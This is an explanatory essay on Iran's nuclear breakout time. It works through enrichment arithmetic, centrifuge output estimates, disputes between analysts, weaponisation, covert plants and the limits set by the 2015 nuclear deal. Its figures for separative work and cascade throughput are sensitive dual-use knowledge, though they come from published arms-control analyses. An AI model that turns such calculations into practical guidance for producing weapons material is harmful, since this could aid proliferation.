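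Most of the work comes early partly because the amount of material shrinks and partly because of the shape of V. The second derivative of V is about 20,000 at the concentration of natural uranium and 16 at 50%. Raising the concentration of a kilogram of uranium by the same small step therefore takes over a thousand times as much separative work at natural concentration as at 50%.

A large stock saves time because much of the enrichment work is already done, and also because the state can waste some of the uranium. The calculation above assumes that the state enriches its 3.5% uranium until the waste contains only 0.3% uranium-235. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a state in a hurry could push the uranium through faster and discard more uranium-235. If it leaves 1% in the waste, the work falls by a third, from about 1,980 SWU to 1,328, while the feed rises only from 780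 kg to about 990 kg.

The Federation published this arithmetic in 2009, just after Barack Obama revealed a hidden Iranian plant near Qom, now known as Fordow. News reports said it would hold 3,000 centrifuges. The Federation then estimated that an IR-1 produced 0.5 SWU a year. At that rate, the plant would have needed over four years to make enough uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, or less than a year if it started with 3.5% enriched uranium from Iran's main plant at Natanz.

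In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Goldston (2026) applied the same method to the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% that Iran held just before the June 2025 strikes. He estimated that Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into that stock, roughly half of all the separative work in its enriched uranium. Raising the whole stock to 90%, which would have given Iran enough for nine bombs, would have taken only another 564 SWU, about 1% of the work already done. He calculated that a single cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's newer models, could produce enough for one bomb every 25 days.

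The stock contained more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235 but would yield only nine bombs, because some of the uranium-235 would be left in the waste. Goldston's figures are consistent with waste that is still about 20% uranium-235. If Iran reduced that to 0.3%, the formula gives about 1,330 SWU and enough material for ten bombs. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on the assumed waste level, but using 0.3% would raise it only to between 2 and 3%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

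### Why experts get different answers

The most obvious source of disagreement is the output of each centrifuge, because outsiders cannot measure it directly. They estimate it by taking the amount of enriched uranium that inspectors report, using the formula to convert it into SWU, and dividing by the number of machines. For the IR-1, Heinonen gives a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons programmes, uses 0.79.

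Such a range can come from different assumptions about how much uranium-235 remains in the waste. The Wisconsin Project estimates that about 9,000 IR-1s could make about 1,960 kg of 3.5% enriched uranium a year. If the waste contains 0.4% uranium-235, the formula gives 0.79 SWU per machine, which matches the project's rating. If it contains 0.3%, the same output implies 0.95 SWU per machine.

The assumed tails assay has little effect on the estimate if an analyst uses the same one throughout, because it changes the machine rating and the work needed for a bomb in the same direction. At 0.4%, those 9,000 machines need 8.0 months to make 27.8 kg from natural uranium, and at 0.3% they need 7.6. But an analyst who takes the machine rating from one source and the bomb requirement from another can get anything from 6.7 to 9 months, even with correct arithmetic, if the two sources assume different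 tails assays.

The project adds two reasons for doubt. More machines may have been running when inspectors were away, which would make each one look more productive than it was. Iran may also have sometimes slowed its machines on purpose.

Output estimates for the newer centrifuges are even less certain. Iran says an IR-6 does about 10 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, assume 6.6, and Goldston's estimate from inspection data works out at 5.2. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that more than a decade of IAEA reports covers the IR-1, but nothing comparable exists for the newer centrifuges. It also cites a New York Times report that the United States runs its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions.

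Experts also disagree about how much uranium counts as one bomb's worth. The IAEA's definition gives 27.8 kg, and Heinonen uses 27 kg. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group founded by the physicist David Albright, uses 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains slightly less uranium-235 than the IAEA's quantity. The Wisconsin Project assumes 16 kg in the finished weapon and adds an allowance for processing losses, for a total of 20 kg. Using this smaller amount reduces the work needed, starting from natural uranium, to about 4,000 SWU.

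These choices can cancel out or add up, so two analysts who agree on one scenario may still be using different assumptions. Heinonen combined 5,000 SWU with 1 SWU per machine a year, and the Wisconsin Project combined 4,000 with 0.79, so both estimate between six and seven months for 9,000 machines starting from natural uranium. If Iran starts from its 3.5% stock, Heinonen estimates three months and the Wisconsin Project 1.6, mainly because the Wisconsin Project assumes a smaller bomb and more uranium-235 left in the waste.

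The weight of a uranium stock can mislead because some figures include the fluorine in uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and others don't. Fluorine accounts for about a third of the gas's weight. The Wisconsin Project wrote in 2015 that one bomb needed 1,053 kg of low-enriched material, and the 2020 edition of its *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gave 685 kg. The figure fell mainly because the earlier one is the weight of the gas and the later one is the weight of the uranium in it. The assumed enrichment also changed slightly.

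The enrichment level is also uncertain, because the IAEA reports batches as enriched "up to" a certain percentage. Lincy and Milhollin therefore treat Iran's 60% stock as 54%, and they assume 1% waste. They calculate 96 SWU per bomb, compared with a little over 60 in Goldston's calculation, even though they assume a smaller bomb.

The number of centrifuges seems the easiest input to check, since inspectors count them, but analysts must still decide whether to include idle ones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) put Iran's operating capacity at about 19,000 SWU a year, and at 34,500 if every installed centrifuge ran. Including the idle ones cuts the calculated breakout time by nearly half. The gap was proportionally smaller in the Institute's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025), which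 put capacity at about 43,800 SWU a year for the centrifuges that were enriching and 58,800 for all those installed. The higher figure is reasonable for a state that has decided to hurry, if its idle centrifuges work and can start quickly.

The formula also omits the delays from adapting a plant for higher enrichment and from the centrifuges that will break in the process. The Arms Control Association lists both among the main reasons why estimates vary, along with how quickly a state could install more machines. These delays matter more when the stock is more highly enriched. A month of preparation extends an eight-month estimate to nine months, but a six-day estimate to about five weeks. For a state with a large stock at 60%, breakout time depends mainly on how well it has prepared, so a more precise SWU figure would barely improve the estimate.

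### The Iranian study of 2014

In June 2014, during the negotiations that led to the nuclear deal, a quasi-official Iranian website published an eight-page study called *How Long Would an Iranian 'Breakout' Really Take?* It was the Iranian government's first detailed estimate, according to a New York Times report in the Star Tribune. Until then, Iran had publicly maintained that it had never studied what it would take to amass the fuel for a weapon.

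John Kerry, the US secretary of state, had said in April that Iran needed two months to make enough uranium for a bomb. According to The Iran Primer's *Nuclear Timelines*, the Iranian analysts said it would take 18 to 24 months. They estimated the capacity of Iran's centrifuges at 6,860 to 10,800 SWU a year, which meant 12 to 18 months of enrichment, and added at least six months to rearrange the cascades. With the time needed to turn the uranium into metal and shape it, their estimate rose to three years or more, not counting warhead design.

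The Institute replied within the same framework. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, accepted the study's range for the machines, though they thought the lower end more likely, and changed the other inputs one at a time:

| Step | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|
| Iranian figure, before set-up time | 12–18 months |
| Use 6,000 SWU per bomb, not 10,000 | 6.7–10.5 months |
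| Start from the 3.5% stock, not natural uranium | 2.2–3.5 months |
| Run all 18,000 installed IR-1s, not just the 9,000 enriching | 1.1–1.8 months |
| Add some weeks for set-up | roughly 2–3 months |

The largest correction comes from counting Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium. Iran had more than enough of it for a bomb, and leaving it out triples the estimated breakout time. The study did not openly state that it left the stock out. Albright and Stricker inferred this from the 6,000 SWU figure, which fits only a start from natural uranium.

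The Iranian analysts defended their increase from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU by arguing that an inexperienced country loses material while it learns, and that some is lost in every chemical step. Albright and Stricker replied that the study's machine ratings already allowed for inefficiency, so it counted the inefficiency twice. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies objected in The Iran Primer's *Iran Fact File* that the 25 kg quantity already includes processing losses and that many analysts think it too high. A beginner would waste some uranium, but that hardly justifies two-thirds more work when the 25 kg already allows for losses.

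The six-month set-up time is harder to judge from outside. Albright and Stricker said the changeover would take weeks, and noted that Iranian nuclear officials had talked of reconnecting cascades in about a day. They gave little detail because the subject is sensitive, so readers can't fully check their estimate. The Iranian study gave no public evidence for the six-month figure either.

The Institute's weakest step is to halve the time by switching on 9,000 idle machines, which assumes that they would all start promptly and run as well as the others. Without that step, and with a few weeks added for set-up, the estimate is about three to four months, which is longer than Kerry's figure but far shorter than 18 months. The Iranian total was also inflated because it was calculated as if most of the later steps would happen one after another, whereas a state in a hurry would build its metal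 plant while the centrifuges were still running.

Both sides had a stake in the estimate. Iran wanted to keep more centrifuges than the other governments would accept, and a long breakout time made that look harmless. Albright and Stricker were defending their own institute's published estimate of about two months, but they showed each step of their calculation, so a reader who rejects one of their assumptions can still see what follows from the rest.

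### Two ways of doing the sum

Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen bomb test, produced a spreadsheet that does the first half of the calculation. The user enters the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the waste and the product, and the spreadsheet returns the SWU needed per kilogram of product. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute reports its results for uranium enriched to 90%, with 0.4% left in the waste. Each kilogram takes 170.42 SWU from natural uranium, 63.29 from uranium at 3.67%, and 17.70 from uranium at 19.75%.

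Garwin's figures are for an ideal cascade, in which no stage undoes the separation achieved by another. Henderson notes that they assume perfect performance, which is unlikely even without the sabotage of Iran's programme. The spreadsheet has no input for set-up time or breakage, and the user has to enter the plant's capacity.

The calculation also doesn't show whether the country has enough uranium to feed the centrifuges. In Henderson's example, a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, fed with 19.75% enriched uranium, could make 338 kg of weapons-grade uranium annually, or about one bomb's worth a month. The first bomb would require about 130 kg of that feed. Iran had diluted or converted its earlier stock of 19.75% uranium after an interim nuclear deal in 2013, and it resumed production only in January 2021. The monthly figure therefore described the centrifuges' capacity, and it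 would have become a breakout time only once Iran had enough feed.

The Institute's calculator is meant to correct for these things. Albright and Burkhard (2019) introduced it in *New Estimates of Iran's Breakout Capabilities at Declared Sites* to estimate "realistic, minimum breakout times". They lengthen the ideal-cascade figures using computer simulations by the Institute and centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia, and data on how Iran's machines have actually run. They think the unadjusted figures seriously underestimate the breakout time for a small, less advanced programme such as Iran's.

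For their 2020 estimates in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard also took 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium as the target and counted the centrifuges installed at Iran's two main plants. They left out uranium enriched to less than 2% because it would be awkward to use and would save little time. They assumed that Iran would gradually bring stored centrifuges back into use during the breakout.

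Their estimate for February 2020 varied by about a month depending on the average enrichment of Iran's usable stock, which was uncertain. If the stock averaged 4.5%, Iran needed about 3.5 months, including set-up. If it averaged 3.5%, there was not quite enough for a bomb, so Iran would have had to enrich some natural uranium as well, and the time rose to 4.6 months. Their published range of 3.1 to 4.6 months is wider partly because only the upper figure includes set-up time.

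Albright and Burkhard call the result a "credible worst-case estimate" and say it is not their best guess. Iran's programme has often run into trouble, but they do not try to predict how much it would meet in a real breakout, because they think nobody can assign sensible probabilities to the possible delays and Iran might do better than its record. This is a fair way to measure a risk, but people who quote the number often treat it as a forecast. Nobody can check it against experience because, as Lincy and Milhollin point out, no country has ever diverted an inspected plant and rushed to build a bomb.

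A worst-case estimate also depends on which possibilities the analyst considers credible. For the limits that took effect under the nuclear deal in January 2016, the Institute's calculator gives 12.4 months if Iran reinstalls only its old IR-1s. If Iran also reinstalls the 1,000 better IR-2m machines it had in storage, the estimate falls to seven or eight months. The US Department of Energy assumed the IR-2ms would stay in storage. Albright and Burkhard thought Iran was more likely to use them early, because they were among its best machines and it had many of them.

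## What does a breakout figure leave out?

Even if analysts agreed on every input, a breakout estimate would cover only the production of material for one bomb, at plants outsiders know about, by a government that has already decided to build it. Critics object to each of these limits. Defenders of the measure accept most of them, but think producing the material is the stage that matters most to anyone trying to stop a weapons programme.

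### From material to a weapon

Breakout time covers only making enough fuel for a weapon, but people often mistake it for the time a state needs to build a bomb. The headline of Bernard (2023), *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, overstates the estimate it reported, which was that Iran could make enough fuel for a weapon in 12 days. The centrifuges produce a gas, which the state still has to turn into metal and shape into a core. It also has to combine the core with the other components and, if it wants to use a missile, build a warhead small enough to fit.

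Experts disagree about how long this takes. The estimates below come from *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015), an essay by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group; the Arms Control Association; *Disruption or Dismantlement*, by the Washington think tank CSIS; and *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

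| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis Group, 2015 | From material to a missile warhead | 6–18 months |
| Former US officials, cited by the Arms Control Association in 2020 | Weaponisation | About a year |
| Israeli assessment of June 2020, cited by the Arms Control Association | Building a bomb after a decision to do so | About two years |
| US intelligence before the June 2025 strikes, cited by CSIS | Assembling a deliverable weapon | At least 3 months |
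| US intelligence before the strikes, cited by the Miami Herald | Material and bomb together | 3–6 months |
| US intelligence after the strikes, cited by the Miami Herald | Material and bomb together | 9–12 months |

Estimates vary partly because the weapons differ. A crude device takes less time to build than a missile warhead, and CSIS describes reports that by February 2025 Iranian scientists were exploring a faster, cruder route.

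The time a state needs to build a weapon after breakout also depends on how much of the work it has already done. Lincy and Milhollin point out that a state can make the non-nuclear parts while its centrifuges are still running, on a laboratory scale that is hard to detect. IAEA investigators found that between 1999 and 2003 Iran had worked on computer models of an explosion, detonators, firing equipment, a neutron source and a missile payload. Lincy and Milhollin see no conclusive evidence that Iran ever got all the parts to work together, so outsiders have to guess how much work is left.

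Breakout time leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, and this omission matters more as breakout time gets shorter. Under the deal that negotiators were discussing in 2015, Iran would have needed about a year to make the material and, on Crisis Group's estimate, another 6 to 18 months to make the weapon. Breakout time would have covered between 40% and two-thirds of the total, if the steps came one after another. By early 2025, the US estimate was one to two weeks for the material and at least three months for the weapon, so breakout time covered about a seventh of the total at most.

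Breakout time is calculated from centrifuges and uranium stocks, so a state can also move closer to a working bomb, or further from one, without changing it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that Iran quietly advanced its weaponisation work after October 2023 rather than dash for a bomb. American intelligence agencies seem to have been less sure. In mid-2024 they dropped their longstanding statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, but according to press reports that CSIS cites, they still judged in 2025 that it was not actively weaponising. On the other hand, David Albright thinks Israel's killing of leading Iranian nuclear scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

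Leaving out weaponisation is a reasonable choice when deciding how closely to watch a state. If outsiders can't tell how much of the work a state has finished, it is safer to assume that it has finished all of it, as the IAEA does in its conversion times. But this assumption is a poor basis for deciding when to bomb a state. Kelsey Davenport, who wrote the Arms Control Association's 2020 critique, thinks it makes the danger look more immediate than it is and suggests that others must stop a state before it has enough material, which a government could use to justify a military strike. She argues that a strike would only set the programme back and might convince Iran that it needed a bomb.

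### One bomb or five

The usual target of one bomb's worth of material is also questionable, because a single bomb is of little use to a country. Davenport says that a state with only one would be staking everything on an untested device. Testing it would use up the state's material, and other countries would very likely detect the explosion. Crisis Group therefore argues that Iran would need at least two bombs' worth, which would double the breakout estimate, and probably a small arsenal, which would make it several times longer.

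The Wisconsin Project accounts for this objection by calculating the time needed to make enough material for five warheads, the number Iran aimed for when it began weapons work decades ago. In 2020 the project estimated that Iran's 6,104 operating IR-1 centrifuges would need at least 2.3 months to make enough for one bomb and at least three and a half years for five.

Five bombs would take eighteen times as long as one because Iran's stock of enriched uranium was small. It had enough uranium at about 3.6% for one bomb, and enriching that to 90% would take 940 SWU. The other four would have to start from natural uranium and would take about 4,000 SWU each. Iran's centrifuges could do about 4,880 SWU a year, so the four extra bombs would take 3.3 years. The project concluded that Iran could not dash to an arsenal in a practical amount of time. It also concluded that a dash to a single bomb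 would be impractical, since others would probably detect it and Iran could not deter them from retaliating.

By May 2025 the choice of target made little difference to Iran's breakout time. Iran had enough 60% uranium for up to eight warheads on the project's assumptions, and Lincy and Milhollin estimated that it could enrich enough for five within about a week. On their figures, each bomb needed 96 SWU and the plants could supply about 130 a day, so the first would take less than a day of enrichment and all five less than four days. These times are theoretical minimums, but they show that a state with a large, highly enriched stock can make material for a small arsenal almost as quickly as for one bomb. The one-bomb estimate is therefore most misleading when the stock is small. In 2020 it was just over two months, though Iran was years away from an arsenal.

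Defenders of the one-bomb target can answer that an untested bomb may still worry a rival government. According to Fuhrmann, uncertainty about whether North Korea already had a bomb may have made American officials more cautious in 1994. If one possible bomb can have that effect, governments have reason to track how soon a state could make its first. They also need the five-warhead estimate to judge whether a state would think a dash made sense.

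### Plants that inspectors don't know about

Analysts calculate breakout time from centrifuges that inspectors have counted, so the estimate leaves out any plant that nobody outside the country has found. Many experts think a state would make its bomb material in such a plant. US intelligence agencies jointly judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use covert sites to produce highly enriched uranium for a weapon (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Iran*, 2007). Crisis Group lists North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania among the countries that have tried a secret route, with varying success. It adds that Iran built both its main enrichment plants covertly and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies exposed them.

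Analysts can apply the same formula to a plant they have only imagined. Lincy and Milhollin assume a hidden site with 3,000 centrifuges, the number Iran planned for Fordow, and start from natural uranium:

| Centrifuge model | One weapon | Five weapons |
|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 4 months | 20 months |
| IR-6 | 2.5 months | 12 months |

They estimate that either plant would fit into about twice the area of a professional ice hockey rink. Iran could also divide the plant among several smaller buildings. Newer centrifuges make either arrangement easier to hide because each does more work in the same space.

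A former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration argues in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (January 2020) that breakout time would be "much longer" if Iran used only secret sites. The enrichment alone might not have taken much longer. At about the same time, the Wisconsin Project estimated that it would take 2.3 months at the known plants, 3.2 months at a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, and only 1.6 months at a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-6s. But Iran had only about 1,000 IR-2ms in storage and several hundred more at its pilot plant. Before it could start enriching, it would have had to build the hidden plant and make the remaining centrifuges in secret, so the official's claim is more convincing if it includes that work.

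The calculation for a hidden plant also doesn't show how much warning outsiders would get. Four months of enrichment gives them four months to respond only if they find the plant on the day it starts. For this reason, Crisis Group thinks focusing on breakout distracts from the bigger risk of sneak-out and from the transparency and monitoring needed to prevent it.

Limits on declared plants and stocks also slow sneak-out, the secret route to a bomb. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that if Iran could move some of its 20% or 60% uranium to a hidden site, it would need days or weeks of enrichment instead of months. A cap on the stock therefore lengthens both the secret and the open route, as long as inspectors can check that nothing has gone missing.

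The IAEA has had no access to data from Iran's centrifuge factories since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges the country has made. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency reported in November 2026 that it "does not know" the exact location of Iran's declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. Calculating a breakout time for that plant would involve guessing nearly every input. According to Iran Watch's *Our Publications*, the Wisconsin Project responded to the June 2025 strikes by publishing a set of scenarios with secret sites of various sizes and different amounts of surviving uranium. These show the uncertainty better than a single estimate would, but they give governments much less to negotiate over.

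### What the government wants

Davenport's broadest criticism is that breakout time measures technical capacity, while the decision to build a bomb is political. In her view, relying too heavily on the measure makes it seem that Iran will inevitably pursue a weapon and that there is "a technical solution to block what is ultimately a political decision". Limits on centrifuges can increase the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they can't remove what its scientists already know. She still considers the limits critical, and wants governments to combine them with regional security talks and investment in Iran's economy to change its reasons for wanting a weapon.

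The history in the 2007 estimate supports her. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iranian military entities had been working on nuclear weapons under government direction until the autumn of 2003, when Iran halted the programme mainly because of international pressure. They did not know whether it still intended to develop weapons. Meanwhile, Iran resumed declared enrichment in January 2006, and the number of centrifuges enriching at its main plant rose from none in February 2007 to 2,952 that November, according to the inspection data in the Wisconsin Project's timetable. On the agencies' account, Iran was closer to breakout with its weapons programme suspended than it had been when it was trying to build a bomb.

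The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, which would lengthen any calculated breakout time. But the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* warns that the strikes may also have made Iran more motivated to build a weapon to deter further attacks.

James Clapper, US director of national intelligence from 2010 to 2017, repeatedly distinguished Iran's capacity to build nuclear weapons from its intent to do so. In January 2012 he told senators that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, "making the central issue its political will to do so" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence Assessment of Iran's Nuclear Program*). In February 2016 he testified that Iran faced no "insurmountable technical barriers" to producing one (The Iran Primer,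 *U.S. Intelligence Assessment of Iran*). He still treated breakout time as relevant, and in the same testimony credited the nuclear deal with extending the time Iran needed to make fissile material for a weapon from a few months to about a year.

People who prefer to measure capacity reply that outsiders are bad at judging intent. The Jerusalem Center's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007) argues that Israel, as the likeliest target, has to focus on capabilities because intentions "can only be guessed". The 2007 estimate also supports this view. In May 2005 US intelligence agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they were highly confident that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003, before the earlier judgement. Their technical forecast hardly changed, since both estimates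 put the likely danger in the first half of the 2010s or later. A government would have had to change its policy sharply if it had relied on the agencies' view of Iran's intentions, but not if it had relied on their view of its capacity.

Capacity also affects the decision itself. The agencies inferred from the 2003 halt that Iran's leaders were weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a weapon, not rushing to build one regardless of the consequences. Such leaders will care how likely they are to be caught and stopped, and a longer breakout time makes both more likely. Limits on enrichment can therefore influence the political decision, although they can't settle it. The agencies thought that only a decision by Iran to give up its nuclear weapons objective would plausibly keep it from eventually building nuclear weapons, and that such a decision was "inherently reversible".

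### Why defenders still measure the material

The main defence of breakout time is that making the material is both the hardest stage and the easiest to observe. The former official in Defense One calls it "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest and so determines when the whole job can finish. Davenport also calls it arguably the most difficult and resource-intensive step. It has usually required thousands of centrifuges and tonnes of uranium, which inspectors can count and weigh. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors were at Iran's enrichment plants every day. Crisis Group, though critical of the measure, thinks that enriching enough uranium for a bomb would be so brazen that inspectors would probably notice it quickly.

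Outsiders can see much less of the later stages. A state can move a few dozen kilograms of material to any building and finish the weapon there. Davenport concedes that this work is easier to hide and harder to measure, but says there would still be time to intervene. Defenders of breakout time can accept that the time exists but doubt that anyone could use it, because governments can't act against a workshop they haven't found. On this view, producing the material is the last stage at which outsiders can reliably stop a bomb.

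Events since June 2025 support this argument. According to the Miami Herald, the IAEA believes that about half of Iran's 60% uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan but has been unable to confirm it. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, thinks the stock is probably deep underground, where American bombs can't reach it. US officials have considered sending ground troops to retrieve it. If governments have this much trouble locating and reaching material they had tracked for years, they would probably find it even harder to stop a state that had produced a bomb's worth and secretly moved it.

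But the same stock weakens the defence. Enrichment is hard to do and hard to hide when a state starts with natural or reactor-grade uranium. At 60%, nearly all the work is done, and a single cascade could finish a bomb's worth within weeks. An operation that small would not be very difficult to run or easy to find. The last reliable point to act against a state with that much 60% uranium came earlier, while it was still building up the stock at plants that inspectors visited. Breakout time is therefore most useful as a warning when it is still long, and governments that wait for it to become short may have missed their best chance to act.

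The defence also depends on outsiders noticing. According to Zenko's *Highlights of the Global Threat Briefings*, Clapper was asked in 2016 whether the United States would detect a serious Iranian violation in time to act. He said he was confident, but also spoke of "institutional humility", recalling that he had worked on the October 2002 assessment of weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong about Iraq.

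Breakout time is a good estimate of how soon a government could have material for its first bomb if it started today and everything went right at the plants inspectors can see. It also helps compare how much different limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks would slow that government down. It leaves out how soon the government could have a weapon it trusted, whether it has a hidden plant, and whether it will try to build a bomb at all. Judging whether it will try requires a forecast, such as the one in *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), in which the physicist James Acton gives a 50% chance of an Iranian weapon within three years. That forecast depends on what Iran's leaders will decide, which can't be calculated from centrifuges and uranium.

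## Why did the 2015 Iran deal aim for one year?

American officials wanted a year so that, if Iran broke the deal, other governments could find out and still have time to stop it. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The argument for warning time dates from the early years of nuclear weapons. It explains why two or three months was too little, but does much less to explain why the target was twelve months rather than nine or eighteen.

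### Early warning, from 1946 to the IAEA

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, listed what any system for controlling atomic energy would have to do. One requirement was to give clear danger signals if a nation took steps towards atomic war. These signals "must flash early enough to leave time adequate" for other nations to act, alone or together.

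Barnard and colleagues did not believe that inspection alone could achieve this. Guarding a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would cause resentment wherever they went. More fundamentally, making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve mostly the same operations, so inspectors would have to work out what the operator intended. The group therefore proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any nation that opened its own mine or plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the purpose was.

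They were willing to leave some power reactors in national hands if the fuel was "denatured", or altered so that it was hard to use in a bomb. They estimated that a nation that seized this fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons, which would give other countries that much warning. The estimate depended on denaturing, which they admitted that later discoveries might undo. Specialists now treat almost all plutonium as usable in a weapon, so for plutonium fuel the warning would probably have been much shorter.

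Governments never adopted the plan, and the IAEA has had to inspect plants that nations own. Under its safeguards glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should detect missing material in roughly the time the agency estimates it would take to turn that material into bomb parts. For uranium enriched below 20%, that estimate is 3 to 12 months.

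An agency that only just met this rule would raise the alarm as the state was finishing the parts, leaving no time to respond. In practice there would probably be some time, because the conversion times are pessimistic. But the rule only allows time for inspectors to do their work, and other governments need more time to respond.

### The time left to respond

In a fact sheet for the Washington Institute in March 2015, a few months before the deal, Olli Heinonen treated breakout time as detection time plus "action time". The time left for governments to act, or response window, is therefore:

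response window = breakout time − detection time

Heinonen thought inspectors would need at most two weeks to detect a violation that Iran made no effort to hide. The IAEA's governing board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran tried to conceal the violation, the evidence would probably come from dust samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and repeat samples would take at least another month. Subtracting these delays from different breakout times gives:

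| Breakout time | Window after an open violation (about 1 month to confirm) | Window after a concealed one (about 3 months to confirm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 months | 1–2 months | None |
| 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |

Before the deal, then, Iran could have cheated secretly and finished before anyone was sure. Heinonen expected only three or four months to act after a concealed violation, which he called "an extremely short time". That fits the breakout time of seven to eight months he calculated for the terms then reported in the press. A one-year breakout time would leave longer to act. He also warned that Iran could spend many months disputing whether it had broken the deal.

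US officials used the same reasoning less formally. When a senator asked John Kerry in April 2014 whether negotiators were aiming for a year, he would not commit to that, but said six to twelve months was "significantly more" than the existing two, according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry*. By the following April, a year was the stated goal. Barack Obama told NPR (2015) that if Iran threw out the inspectors and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond". Expelling the inspectors would itself raise the alarm, leaving nearly the whole year to respond, but there would be less time if Iran cheated in secret.

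Neither man explained in these remarks how long a response would take. The year looks more like a judgement about what was useful and obtainable than the result of a calculation. Obama also wanted to speed up the response, and said sanctions would return without a vote that one member of the UN Security Council could block, though negotiators still had to settle the details.

### What Iran accepted

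The limits are in EEAS's *Annex I*, which the EU's diplomatic service published as part of the deal. The main ones, with durations counted from the day the deal took effect in January 2016, are:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Newer centrifuges | Testing on a small scale, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years |
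| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material; at most 1,044 IR-1s | 15 years |
| Surplus centrifuges | In storage at Natanz, under continuous monitoring | 15 years |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing of used fuel | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotors | IAEA monitoring of stocks and production | 20 years |
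| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring of all supplies | 25 years |
| Work on weapon design | Ban on several activities, such as computer models of a nuclear explosion | No end date |

The deal's limits on centrifuges and on the stock of enriched uranium determine breakout time. Its other limits mostly block ways around these two or help outsiders notice a violation. At Fordow, for example, Iran could use up to 348 centrifuges to make isotopes for medicine and industry, but the rest had to stand idle.

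The plutonium terms also gave a long margin. Iran agreed to fill the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a new design. Based on the design figures in the annex, each fuel load would contain about 1.1 kg of plutonium after roughly 250 days of operation, so the reactor would have to run for about five years to produce the IAEA's 8 kg. Iran would also need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, which the deal banned, and it had promised to send the used fuel abroad.

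Monitoring was meant to shorten detection time. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, and instruments would measure enrichment levels continuously and send the readings to the IAEA's workspace there. Continuous measurement should catch a change in enrichment at a declared plant much faster than dust samples could.

The deal also allowed Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz for 15 years. If inspectors found an enrichment plant anywhere else, they could show a violation without proving what the plant was for. This applied the 1946 idea of making the operation itself illegal, although Iran, rather than an international authority, still owned Natanz.

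### How the limits add up to a year

The 5,060 permitted IR-1s produce about 4,550 SWU a year, at 0.9 SWU each. Making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU, on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation. But Iran's permitted stock would give it a head start. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and producing that much uranium at 3.67% takes about 940 SWU. The permitted machines would take 11.7 months to supply the remaining 4,420 SWU or so.

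The same method shows what each limit contributes:

| | Several tonnes of 3.5% gas, as in 2015 | 300 kg of 3.67% gas |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s enriching, as in 2015 | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s enriching | 5 months | 12 months |

Neither limit alone would have brought the breakout time close to a year. The 300 kg would have yielded just over a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. Uranium made into approved reactor fuel didn't count towards the 300 kg. To stop Iran from using this fuel as a reserve, the deal barred it for 15 years from building a plant to turn fuel plates back into gas.

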